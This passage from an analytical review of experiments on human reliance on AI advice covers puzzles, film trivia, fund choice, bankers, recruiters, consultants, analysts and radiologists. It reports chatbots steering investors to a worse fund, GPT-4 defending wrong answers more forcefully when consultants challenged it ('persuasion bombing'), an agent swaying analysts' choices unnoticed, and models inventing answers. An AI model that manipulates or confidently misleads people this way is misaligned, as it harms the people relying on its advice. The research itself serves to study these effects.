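| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 79.8% figure overstates how often wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one, because people got more than half of the puzzles wrong even without help. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles. If the chatbot had no effect when people left the chat closed, the whole loss came from the 53% of puzzles on which they opened it. That is about 27 right answers lost for every 100 wrong answers the chatbot gave.

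Right advice helped more than wrong advice hurt. On these figures, people would have done as well with the chatbot as without it if it had been right only 36% of the time and they had used it in the same way.

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. However, they inferred the lack of scrutiny from the answers people gave. Someone who wrongly concluded on her own that the ball cost 10 cents, and then saw the chatbot agree, would count as having surrendered. The evidence on confidence is more direct. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, against 65% for those without it, and their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less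 likely to.

In a second experiment, a 30-second limit on each puzzle lowered accuracy with the AI from 51.9% to 38.9%. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit changed how well people told right advice from wrong.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% among the other participants. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

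This result needs qualifying because, as the table shows, incentives and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone. Wrong advice left people 11.7 points below their unaided accuracy without incentives and feedback, and 18.7 points below it with them. The unaided figures come from a single puzzle per person, and the difference between the two gaps is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that incentives and feedback reduced the damage from wrong advice relative to working alone. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. This matters for professionals who get little feedback, such as a loan officer who waits three years to see whether a firm defaults.

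### Questions the AI gets wrong

An adviser who is unsure about a file can accept or reject the AI's rating, but she can also say that she doesn't know and ask for more documents or refer the case to a colleague. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know.

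In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always invent an answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI.

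The fourth experiment, with 843 participants, added financial incentives. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| AI on request, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI on request, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

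When no money was at stake, the share of correct answers fell by more than half, so the AI's made-up answers must have replaced some that people would have got right, not only blanks. In an earlier experiment, people without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100, and people with AI rated theirs at 76.

With financial incentives, people asked for advice less often and answered more accurately. But based on the figures in the table, the average participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and the average participant without it about 3 cents. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, as a bank's rating would, and the results were much the same.

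Whether it was sensible to follow the AI depends on what participants could have known, and nobody had told them that the researchers had picked questions it would fail. A person who has often received good answers from chatbots has some reason to believe the next one. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results because the advice was usually wrong. The experiments do show that people couldn't reliably tell when to stop believing the AI, and that they felt much surer with a wrong answer than with no answer. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether an AI that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" responses to the same degree.

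Because of how the questions were chosen, the results also can't be used to estimate how often AI is wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues tried three newer models, including GPT-5.5, and all three failed the hardest question but often got the others right.

### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

Advice can also be wrong because whoever set up the system wanted it to be. In an online experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index and differed only in their fees. Fund A charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3%.

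Each person had already fixed the amount she would invest in each of six periods, and this amount determined which fund was better. If she invested 45 units, Fund A would leave her the equivalent of (45 − 2) × 0.91, or 39.1 units, and Fund B would leave her (45 − 6) × 0.97, or 37.8. If she invested 100, Fund A would leave her 89.2 and Fund B 91.2. Any rise or fall in the index would multiply both figures equally, so one fund dominated the other, in economists' terms, meaning that it was better whatever the market did and however much risk the investor liked.

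A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini promoted a randomly chosen fund to some investors. When the researchers asked it neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time. Other investors received advice from a person who would earn a commission if they chose a particular fund.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
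|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professional on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The chatbot therefore raised that share considerably when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by slightly more when it promoted the worse one. Investors in the second row knew that another participant, playing the bank, could earn a bonus from their choice, but not which choice would earn it. Knowing about the bonus made no detectable difference. In a University of Bayreuth press release (2026), Herweg concluded that transparency about the use of AI is not enough and that providers should have to align their systems with customers' interests.

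Wrong advice also misled people who would have chosen well without it. Among those who had invested enough for Fund B to be better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted Fund A. Some of them may have been right by luck, since simply picking the lower percentage fee also led to Fund B. Even so, the chatbot's advice led many of them to abandon a rule that gave the right answer.

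The chatbot was more persuasive than the lay advisers. The comparison with professionals is less certain, because only 200 investors received professional advice and the difference was not significant when the adviser promoted the worse fund. Greubel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to rate the conversations for persuasiveness, and its ratings accounted for much of the chatbot's advantage over people. But GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's side of those conversations, and it may have rated its own style more highly.

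Other evidence suggests that people are quite willing to take financial advice from AI. Participants in Merkle's *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), cited by Greubel and colleagues, were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. But the effect may not last. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that AI's advantage over paid human persuaders shrank with repeated interactions. Most investors in the fund experiment sent the chatbot only a few messages.

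### Averages across many experiments

These experiments show what happens when advice is wrong, but an employer also needs to know whether people do better with AI overall. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each difference in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring.

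On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

One of the pooled studies shows both patterns, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI in two tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, that would be encouraging for professionals.

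These results mostly predate chatbots, and the loss changed over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023. The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI and pools 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

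AI agents found the papers and extracted the data for the update. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong. But the same pattern has appeared in two sets of experiments that barely overlap and used different kinds of AI.

### Why people seem to follow AI both too much and too little

When people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they must have rejected some of its good advice. The American fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also rejected good advice. It may seem odd that people give AI too little influence when checking facts but accept four fifths of its wrong answers to a puzzle.

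Much of the difference comes from how often the advice is wrong. Suppose people follow 92.7% of right answers and 79.8% of wrong ones, as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. If the AI is right half the time, in 100 consultations they will accept about 40 wrong answers and reject about 4 right ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they will accept about 4 wrong answers and reject about 7 right ones. The same behaviour looks like over-reliance in the first case and mostly like under-reliance in the second. An experiment in which the AI is almost always wrong, like the one with film questions, can hardly detect under-reliance.

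People can also fail to use good advice by never asking for it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants left the chat closed on 46% of the puzzles for which it had the right answer, and they got 29% of those puzzles wrong.

The form of the question probably also affects how far people follow advice. People making numerical estimates can compromise between their own estimate and the advice, and they usually move less than halfway towards it. Someone who can't remember the colour of a uniform has no answer of their own to weigh against the advice, and can't compromise between two colours.

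### From lay participants to professionals

An employer can't use laboratory results to estimate how large these effects would be in its own workplace. The participants were mostly online workers with only cents at stake, they used the AI in a single session, and the researchers gave them far more wrong advice than a bank would tolerate. People might respond to a wrong answer in the same way at work, and their response probably depends on whether they can recognise the answer as wrong.

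A loan officer can check advice against the accounts, whereas a participant trying to remember a film has only her memory to go on. The fund experiment is the closest to bank work in this respect, and the most worrying. The investors had both fees on the screen and could have checked the chatbot's claim with a few lines of arithmetic, yet most of those steered towards the worse fund still chose it. However, they were playing clients, and the professionals in that experiment gave advice rather than receiving it.

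The pooled results don't show whether professionals would do better. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant. In the 2026 update, crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, but the others included students and anyone else recruited elsewhere, and the analysis was exploratory. Expertise could also help or hurt. Logg and colleagues' forecasters discounted good advice, while Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that experts become complacent about automation just as novices do. An expert may catch more of the AI's errors but also reject more of its good advice. Finding out which effect is larger would require experiments that give professionals both right and wrong advice on their own kind of work.

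## Experiments with bankers, recruiters, consultants and analysts

Researchers have tested AI advice on working professionals much less often than on online volunteers, and usually in smaller numbers. One experiment had 27 bankers and another had 50 analysts. The small samples make the results less precise, but the participants were doing a version of their own job. One experiment also followed the advice to the bank's clients, who have to act on a recommendation without seeing how the adviser reached it.

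### Bankers with the final say

The experiment closest to the example of the loan adviser took place at one of Germany's largest savings banks in 2021. The bank was considering a product that would let customers invest in other people's personal loans, and those customers would need advice on which loans to back. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to give this advice, using about a million past loans from a peer-to-peer lending platform and seven facts about each one, including the amount, the interest rate, and the borrower's income and occupation. When tested on loans it had not seen, the network correctly predicted in 73% of cases whether the borrower would default.

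Twenty-seven experienced bankers from two branches then each judged ten loans drawn at random from a set of 24. For each loan, they rated the risk on the bank's seven-level scale and recommended whether to invest, then saw the AI's risk rating and gave both answers again. The researchers did not show them the AI's recommendation, so that they would think about the rating instead of copying a yes or a no. Each banker received €10 if a randomly chosen first recommendation was right, and another €10 if a randomly chosen final one was.

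After the bankers saw the AI's ratings, their own ratings still differed from the AI's by 0.93 levels on average. Their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases. Agreement was higher on both measures than before they saw the AI's ratings, so the AI had influenced the bankers somewhat, but they had not simply copied it.

The 70% is an agreement rate, not a measure of reliance, because many of the bankers' first answers must already have matched the AI's. Some of the remaining decisions were not overrides in the usual sense. A banker could accept that a loan had a 30% chance of default and still disagree with the AI about whether the interest justified the risk. She had not seen the AI's recommendation, so she would not have known that she was departing from it.

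### What a small null result can show

The bankers' final recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, with a p-value of 0.23. If bankers using the AI were as accurate as the AI alone, a difference at least this large would appear by chance in about 23% of such experiments. Yang and colleagues conclude that letting a banker make the final decision does not compromise the quality of the advice.

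The figures do not support so strong a claim. The experiment did not detect a difference, but an experiment with 27 bankers would often miss one of this size. If the test was two-sided, the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about eight points worse than the AI to about two points better. An 80% chance of detecting a true loss of three points would have required about 140 bankers, assuming that they varied as much as these 27 did.

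A loss of three points would matter to a bank, because it means three more wrong recommendations in every hundred. Based on the experiment, a loss much larger than eight points is unlikely. The bankers are also unlikely to have improved on the AI by much, so the experiment does not support complementarity.

Yang and colleagues are more cautious in the body of their paper than in its summary. They note that the comparison depends on how well the AI predicts and on which 24 loans they selected. They chose a balanced mix of defaults and repayments, whereas most borrowers in an ordinary loan book repay. A banker who is good at spotting rare bad loans might do better or worse with an ordinary loan book than in this experiment.

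The experiment also gave the bankers little opportunity to add anything beyond their experience in interpreting the facts. They saw the same seven facts as the AI, had no accounts to read and no borrower to meet, and spent about ten minutes on all ten loans. In Amin and colleagues' model, a person with AI advice is least likely to outperform the better of the two alone when their information overlaps in this way. The result therefore provides little evidence about an adviser who knows something the AI doesn't, such as that a large order came in last week.

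### The effect of a banker on the client

In the second stage, the researchers offered the advice to real customers who visited the bank's branches. They gave each customer money to invest and showed everyone the same ten loans. The customer rated the risks and decided which loans to back, then received advice and decided again. The researchers randomly assigned customers to one of three groups:

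- The first group received the AI's advice and knew that it came from an AI.
- The second received the advice that bankers had produced with the AI, and knew that a banker and an AI had both been involved.
- The third received the same advice as the second, but heard only about the banker.

For the second and third groups, the researchers used the most common answer among the bankers who had judged each loan. The AI's advice and the bankers' advice were each correct on seven of the ten loans. The two sets of advice differed on two loans, so the bankers must have corrected one of the AI's mistakes and introduced one of their own.

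Customers' final decisions followed the advice more closely when they knew that a banker had been involved, and the effect was stronger for riskier loans. To find out why, Yang and colleagues compared the second and third groups. If customers had believed that a banker and an AI together gave better advice than a banker alone, the second group should have followed the advice more than the third, but there was no significant difference between them.

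The AI and the bankers did not give identical advice, so the difference between the first two groups could partly reflect what the advice said. To test this, the researchers ran an online experiment in which everyone received the same advice and only its stated source changed. The results were consistent with those from the branches. The banker's involvement seemed to work mainly by increasing what the researchers call emotional trust, meaning that people felt more comfortable relying on the source. The researchers found no evidence that people followed the banker because they expected more accurate advice, although some customers may well have done so.

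Customers in this experiment earned more by following the advice, because it was right more often than not. But clients who follow advice because they feel reassured by a banker will probably follow bad advice for the same reason. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could work "for better or worse".

A bank could therefore increase its clients' reliance on AI advice by having someone sign it, even if that person doesn't make it more accurate. In this experiment, advisers spent about a minute on each loan before signing, and the customers couldn't have known this. If an adviser relies too much on the AI and signs a mistaken recommendation, the client may accept it even though they would have questioned the same recommendation from a machine.

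People may prefer advice attributed to a human and still find a chatbot's arguments more convincing. This could explain why the bank experiment seems to conflict with the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, in which a chatbot influenced investors more than lay people on commission did. Investors in the fund experiment had a conversation, so the chatbot could answer their objections and make a case. The bank's customers received a fixed recommendation, and the researchers changed only its stated source.

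### Recruiters with a better or a worse AI

The bankers at the savings bank all worked with the same AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua varied the AI's quality to test whether people work less carefully when the AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. One group worked without AI, and the others received recommendations from a perfect AI, a very good one or a weaker one. The recruiters with AI knew which kind they had.

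Recruitment is difficult to study in this way because nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have performed. Dell'Acqua therefore built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested adults' mathematical ability. He asked the recruiters to judge candidates only on that ability, so he could compare each decision with a test score.

Recruiters with a higher-quality AI were less accurate than those with a lower-quality one. They spent less time on each application, put in less effort and were more likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. Recruiters with the lower-quality AI got better at working with it during the experiment.

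More experienced recruiters accounted for most of these effects. They thought for themselves and improved on the weaker AI's recommendations, but did worse than inexperienced recruiters with the higher-quality AI. When an AI is perfect, every override is a mistake, so independent thinking can only do harm. "Falling asleep at the wheel" therefore describes only some of the recruiters. Others may have lost accuracy by rejecting correct advice, which is under-reliance.

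### How a better AI can lead to worse decisions

Dell'Acqua explains the loss of effort with another model of when checking is worth the effort. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and a wrong one 0. Reading the application thoroughly always reveals the truth, but the effort subtracts 0.2. She will read it whenever the AI's confidence is below 80%.

In an invented example, the recruiter has an AI that is always 75% sure of its answer and is right 75% of the time. She would expect to get 0.75 by following it and 0.8 by reading the application (1 for a correct decision, minus 0.2 for reading), so she reads every application and makes no mistakes. With a better AI that is 85% sure and right 85% of the time, she would expect to get 0.85 by following it, so she stops reading and gets 15 of every hundred decisions wrong.

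The recruiter has judged both systems correctly and is slightly better off with the more accurate one, but her employer, who paid for it, gets 15 more mistakes. In Qi and Wang's model, by contrast, a better AI reduces output only if the worker overrates it.

If the AI improves further, mistakes become rarer again, and with a perfect AI they disappear. In Dell'Acqua's model, accuracy falls and then rises as the AI gets better. The fall is exaggerated because a careful recruiter in the model is always right, so decisions are perfect even when the AI is useless. Dell'Acqua notes that with more realistic checking, accuracy would start lower but could still fall before it rose.

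The recruiters' results are no longer recent, and their AI gave simple recommendations about candidates, not the written arguments a chatbot would give. Newer technology does not remove the mechanism, which depends on how accurate the AI is and how much effort a check takes. But the harm was small among Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers, who could check a claim with a quick web search, whereas a recruiter has to infer someone's mathematical ability from an application.

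An employer doesn't need to buy a worse AI, since it could use selective automation or pay people for finding the AI's mistakes. It should also be careful about how it describes the AI to them. The recruiters were told how good their AI was, so the experiment measured their response to that description as well as to the recommendations. A bank that tells its staff a system is highly accurate may see some of the same loss of effort, whether or not the claim is true.

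### Consultants on a problem the AI got wrong

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues reported an experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better work. The researchers also designed a business problem that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong. Consultants had to advise the chief executive of a fictional clothing company on which of its brands to invest in. They were given a spreadsheet that seemed to show the answer, but notes from interviews with the company's staff contained details that changed it.

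About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI chose the right brand, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and some training in how to use it. The training may have made consultants more willing to use a tool that was unsuitable for this problem. Graders rated the recommendations of consultants with AI as better written and argued, even though those recommendations were wrong more often.

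Like the film questions, this problem can't show how often AI is wrong, and a newer model might well solve it. The result is still relevant because most of these consultants could find the answer themselves, yet many failed to do so once the AI had offered a different one.

In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo and colleagues studied how GPT-4 responded when Boston Consulting Group consultants questioned its answers before accepting them. The consultants checked facts, pointed out errors and pushed back against its conclusions. The model often defended its original answer more confidently, with more arguments and data, which the researchers called "persuasion bombing".

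Their study analysed conversations and did not randomly assign consultants to challenge the model or not, so it can't show how many would have done better without challenging it. It does show why a conversation with the AI is a poor substitute for checking its advice. If an adviser questions a loan rating and the system gives three more reasons for it, all three may come from the same accounts it used for the original rating. Treating them as new evidence would be correlation neglect, and the adviser would learn more by calling the client.

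### Analysts and a coin flip

The recommendations in all these experiments were either right or wrong, but professionals also have to choose between reasonable options. Two good analysts may disagree about how to measure a firm's productivity and may therefore reach different conclusions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far an AI influences such choices. Anthropic, the AI company that employed or sponsored them, published the trial in October 2026. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents it as a test of the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI still make the important decisions.

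Fifty practitioners of causal inference, who use data to work out what effect something has had, spent about an hour analysing an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative. They then recommended whether to extend the programme to all the farms or close it. They worked with Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can write and run analysis code.

Each analyst had to make four choices of method before making the recommendation. For each choice, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. The agent was told to argue honestly for its option, not to misrepresent the data, and to change its position if the evidence clearly went against it.

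The table shows how often analysts chose the option their agent favoured. Turner (2026) describes the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*, and the percentages come from OBOZ.UA's Ukrainian news report *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями*.

| Choice | The two options | Chose the option the agent favoured |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
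| How to weight the farms | Each farm equally, or by how much it produces | 90% |
| How to compare farms | By their change over time, or by their adjusted level of productivity | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | All members, or only those enrolled in the programme | 81% |

On average, analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, they would have agreed with it about 50% of the time by chance. This means an analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when her agent favoured it (about 86%) than when it favoured the alternative (about 14%).

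This is much better evidence of influence than the 70% agreement at the savings bank, where a banker and the AI may have agreed because both had identified a bad loan. The agent's advice to the analyst was random, so she could agree with it only by chance or because it influenced her.

### Persuasion or the absence of an opinion

Analysts who follow the agent may have changed their minds, or they may have had no opinion in the first place. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent stated its preference first in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Much of the 86% therefore probably came from analysts who accepted the first reasonable option they heard.

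Some analysts stated a preference before the agent argued for the other side, and in 60% of these cases they switched to the agent's option. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that when the agent agreed with their first preference, they abandoned it only 6% of the time, so most of the switching was a response to the agent and not ordinary second thoughts. Analysts still kept their own choice in about 40% of the cases where the agent disagreed, so having a view in advance gave them some protection.

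The switching rate is still hard to interpret. An analyst who hears a good argument for a reasonable alternative may be right to change her mind. But the agent would have argued just as readily for her original choice if the coin had landed the other way. According to KIberblick, the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, so analysts often heard only the best case for one side.

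### From the choice of method to the recommendation

The agent also favoured one of the two final recommendations, chosen at random, but its influence here was weaker. When it favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended this, compared with 36% when it favoured closing the programme. In the planned analysis, the agent's preference shifted the recommendation by 17 points (p = 0.069, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* adds that a simpler analysis, without adjustments for differences between participants, gave a p-value of 0.037. It also reports that both tests were one-tailed. Such tests look only for a shift in the expected direction and are easier to pass than two-tailed tests.

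By this stage, analysts could compare their own estimates with a threshold the cooperative had set for how much the programme should raise productivity. The agent's preference seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend something that contradicted their own estimate, but the p-value was 0.110, so this may have been chance.

The direct effect on the recommendation leaves out the agent's earlier influence on the estimate. The programme may pass the threshold if an analyst measures yield per hectare but fail if the analyst takes operating costs into account. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues used only the four coin flips about method to predict whether each analyst would recommend extending or closing the programme. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

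The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it covers at most 50 people, so the 82% is less reliable than the main result. But it suggests that an adviser could reject an AI's recommendation, or never receive one, and still reach the conclusion that the AI's earlier choices made likely. The savings bank withheld the AI's recommendation from its bankers to keep them thinking. This would have done little for these analysts, because their agent had already influenced the figures they based their decision on.

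### What the analysts said about their reasons

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately. When explaining these choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers. Of those who completed the final questionnaire, 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

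These answers were of little use for detecting the agent's influence. OBOZ.UA reports that the agent had about as much influence on analysts who considered the recommendation their own as on those who gave the agent more of the credit. KIberblick reports that analysts who followed the agent every time were as confident as everyone else, and that nobody suspected that the agent's preferences had been fixed in advance.

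The analysts may have answered honestly. An analyst who finds the agent's argument convincing can reasonably give it as her own reason, and she was asked to justify her choice, not to say where the idea came from. Herdagdelen and colleagues can't tell whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along with the agent, and a manager reading the explanations couldn't tell either. If a bank asks its advisers to write down why they agreed with the AI, they may just summarize the AI's reasons.

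### Deference when there is no right answer

Herdagdelen and colleagues describe the 86% as deference, which requires only that the agent's preference settled the choice. It is not a rate of over-reliance, because over-reliance requires wrong advice and both options in this trial were defensible. For the same reason, it is impossible to calculate the analysts' loss of accuracy or the measures that compare a person's first and final answers with the truth.

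TecnoAndroid argues that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not by itself mean giving up one's independence. That seems right when two methods lead to the same recommendation, since an analyst with no preference between them saves time and loses nothing by accepting the agent's suggestion. But in this trial the methods could lead to opposite recommendations, so the cooperative might keep or close its programme depending on a coin flip that neither it nor the analyst knew about. The analyst would have served the cooperative better by reporting that the answer depended on how productivity was measured.

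An ordinary quality review of the code and calculations would not catch this problem, because each choice was acceptable. Turner, who writes about data analysis, says that before putting his name to a piece of work, he wants to be able to explain how its conclusions might change with different choices. It is harder to pass that test by repeating the agent's case for one option.

### How far the analysts' results apply elsewhere

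The researchers strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their effect. An ordinary agent might mention both options or ask the analyst what she thinks, and would then probably have less influence. The 86% is best read as a measure of how much influence an agent can have when it consistently argues for one side.

The participants also had less relevant experience than many professionals do. They knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. A banker who has assessed small firms for twenty years would probably have firmer views about how to do it before seeing an AI's advice. The trial used a single task with synthetic data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

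Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used the agent, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. The agent may have helped, but the analysts who chose to work without it were less experienced on average, so it's unclear how much of the difference the agent caused.

The coin flips may have made the agent's influence less harmful in one respect than it would be in ordinary use, because they spread the analysts across both options for every choice. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Analysts working separately with that agent would tend to make the same choices, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation. If a bank asked a second analyst to repeat an assessment with the same agent,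 the two answers might match only because the agent had the same preferences both times.

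## Experiments with doctors

Unlike the analysts' trial, medical experiments usually have a right answer, so researchers can count errors. The doctor makes the final decision, and researchers can compare it with a reference diagnosis they chose in advance. They can also use past or invented cases, so that wrong advice harms nobody. But the reference diagnosis may be wrong too, because many chest conditions have no definitive test and researchers have to rely on a panel of experts.

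### Radiologists with an AI better than most of them

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford. They first released their results in 2023, and the AI predates them. It was an image classifier that gave the probability of each condition without explanation. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, which the AI had not seen. In two of the three versions of the experiment, each radiologist read the same case with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how the AI changed that radiologist's assessment.

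Five experienced chest radiologists from another hospital provided the reference diagnoses. A condition counted as present if they gave it an average probability above 50%. By this standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists in the experiment.

The AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though the probabilities the radiologists reported moved 18% closer to the AI's and they took about 4% longer with the AI than without it. The clinical history did help, reducing their average error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, which complementarity requires, and the researchers estimated that an ideal combination of the radiologists and the AI would have outperformed the AI alone.

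The AI's average effect was roughly zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it gave a middling probability. Radiologists who had been unsure also did better with the AI, while those who had been confident, and usually right, that the patient didn't have the condition did worse.

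### How the radiologists combined the evidence

A radiologist whose only mistake was giving the AI too little weight would still have gained something from it, so Agarwal and colleagues needed a second mistake to explain why some readings got worse. The one that best fit their data was correlation neglect, in which radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence even though it was based on the same X-ray they had looked at.

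Their estimates come to this in plain terms:

Odds after seeing the AI = (her own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

The strength of the AI's evidence is the odds the AI gives divided by the odds for an average patient. An ideal radiologist would have an exponent of 1 on both terms, but she would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to her.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who has noticed a faint shadow puts this patient's chance at 20%. The AI predicts 30%, which is uncertain but well above 10%, so she takes it as further evidence of disease. With the estimated exponents, she raises her estimate to about 30%. If the AI's prediction was based only on the shadow she had already seen, she should have stayed at 20%.

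The two mistakes partly offset each other in this example. If she had given the AI full weight and still treated its evidence as independent, she would have moved to 49%. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make their estimates worse in such cases, unless they also learned to judge how much of its evidence they already had.

The researchers used the model to sort readings by how much a radiologist would change her assessment if she treated the AI's evidence as independent and gave it full weight. They then measured how her error actually changed.

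| Predicted move | Share of readings | Measured change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| In the right direction and not too far | 25% | −9.5 points |
| In the right direction but too far | 52% | +3.2 points |
| In the wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 points |

Error here is the difference between the probability a radiologist gave and the panel's answer, counted as 100% for yes and 0% for no. The three changes, weighted by their shares, add up to about +0.2 points. The AI greatly improved a quarter of readings and slightly worsened the rest.

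The researchers had not registered this model in advance, and the exponents describe the group rather than each radiologist. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. But *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) provides some support for the finding that people give AI too little weight, because it reached the same conclusion in a separate experiment on AI recommendations.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should decide each case, accounting for the cost of radiologists' time. For one of the two main conditions studied, the best policy assigned radiologists at most 51% of cases, however heavily a missed diagnosis was weighted, and in most of those the radiologist worked without the AI. A hospital that requires a doctor to sign every report can't adopt that policy in full, but it could still withhold the AI's middling probabilities from doctors, since those did the most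 damage.

### Doctors who received planted errors

The radiologists' AI made its own mistakes, but other researchers have planted mistakes in the advice to see whether doctors catch them. In *Trust or Verify?* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues set out a trial of this kind with doctors in Pakistan, and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

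The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included training in how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

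| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in overall scores runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so the harm is unlikely to be due to chance. If the errors had no effect on the three cases with sound advice, scores on the other three fell by an average of about 28 points. The effect on doctors who read the bad advice was probably larger, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

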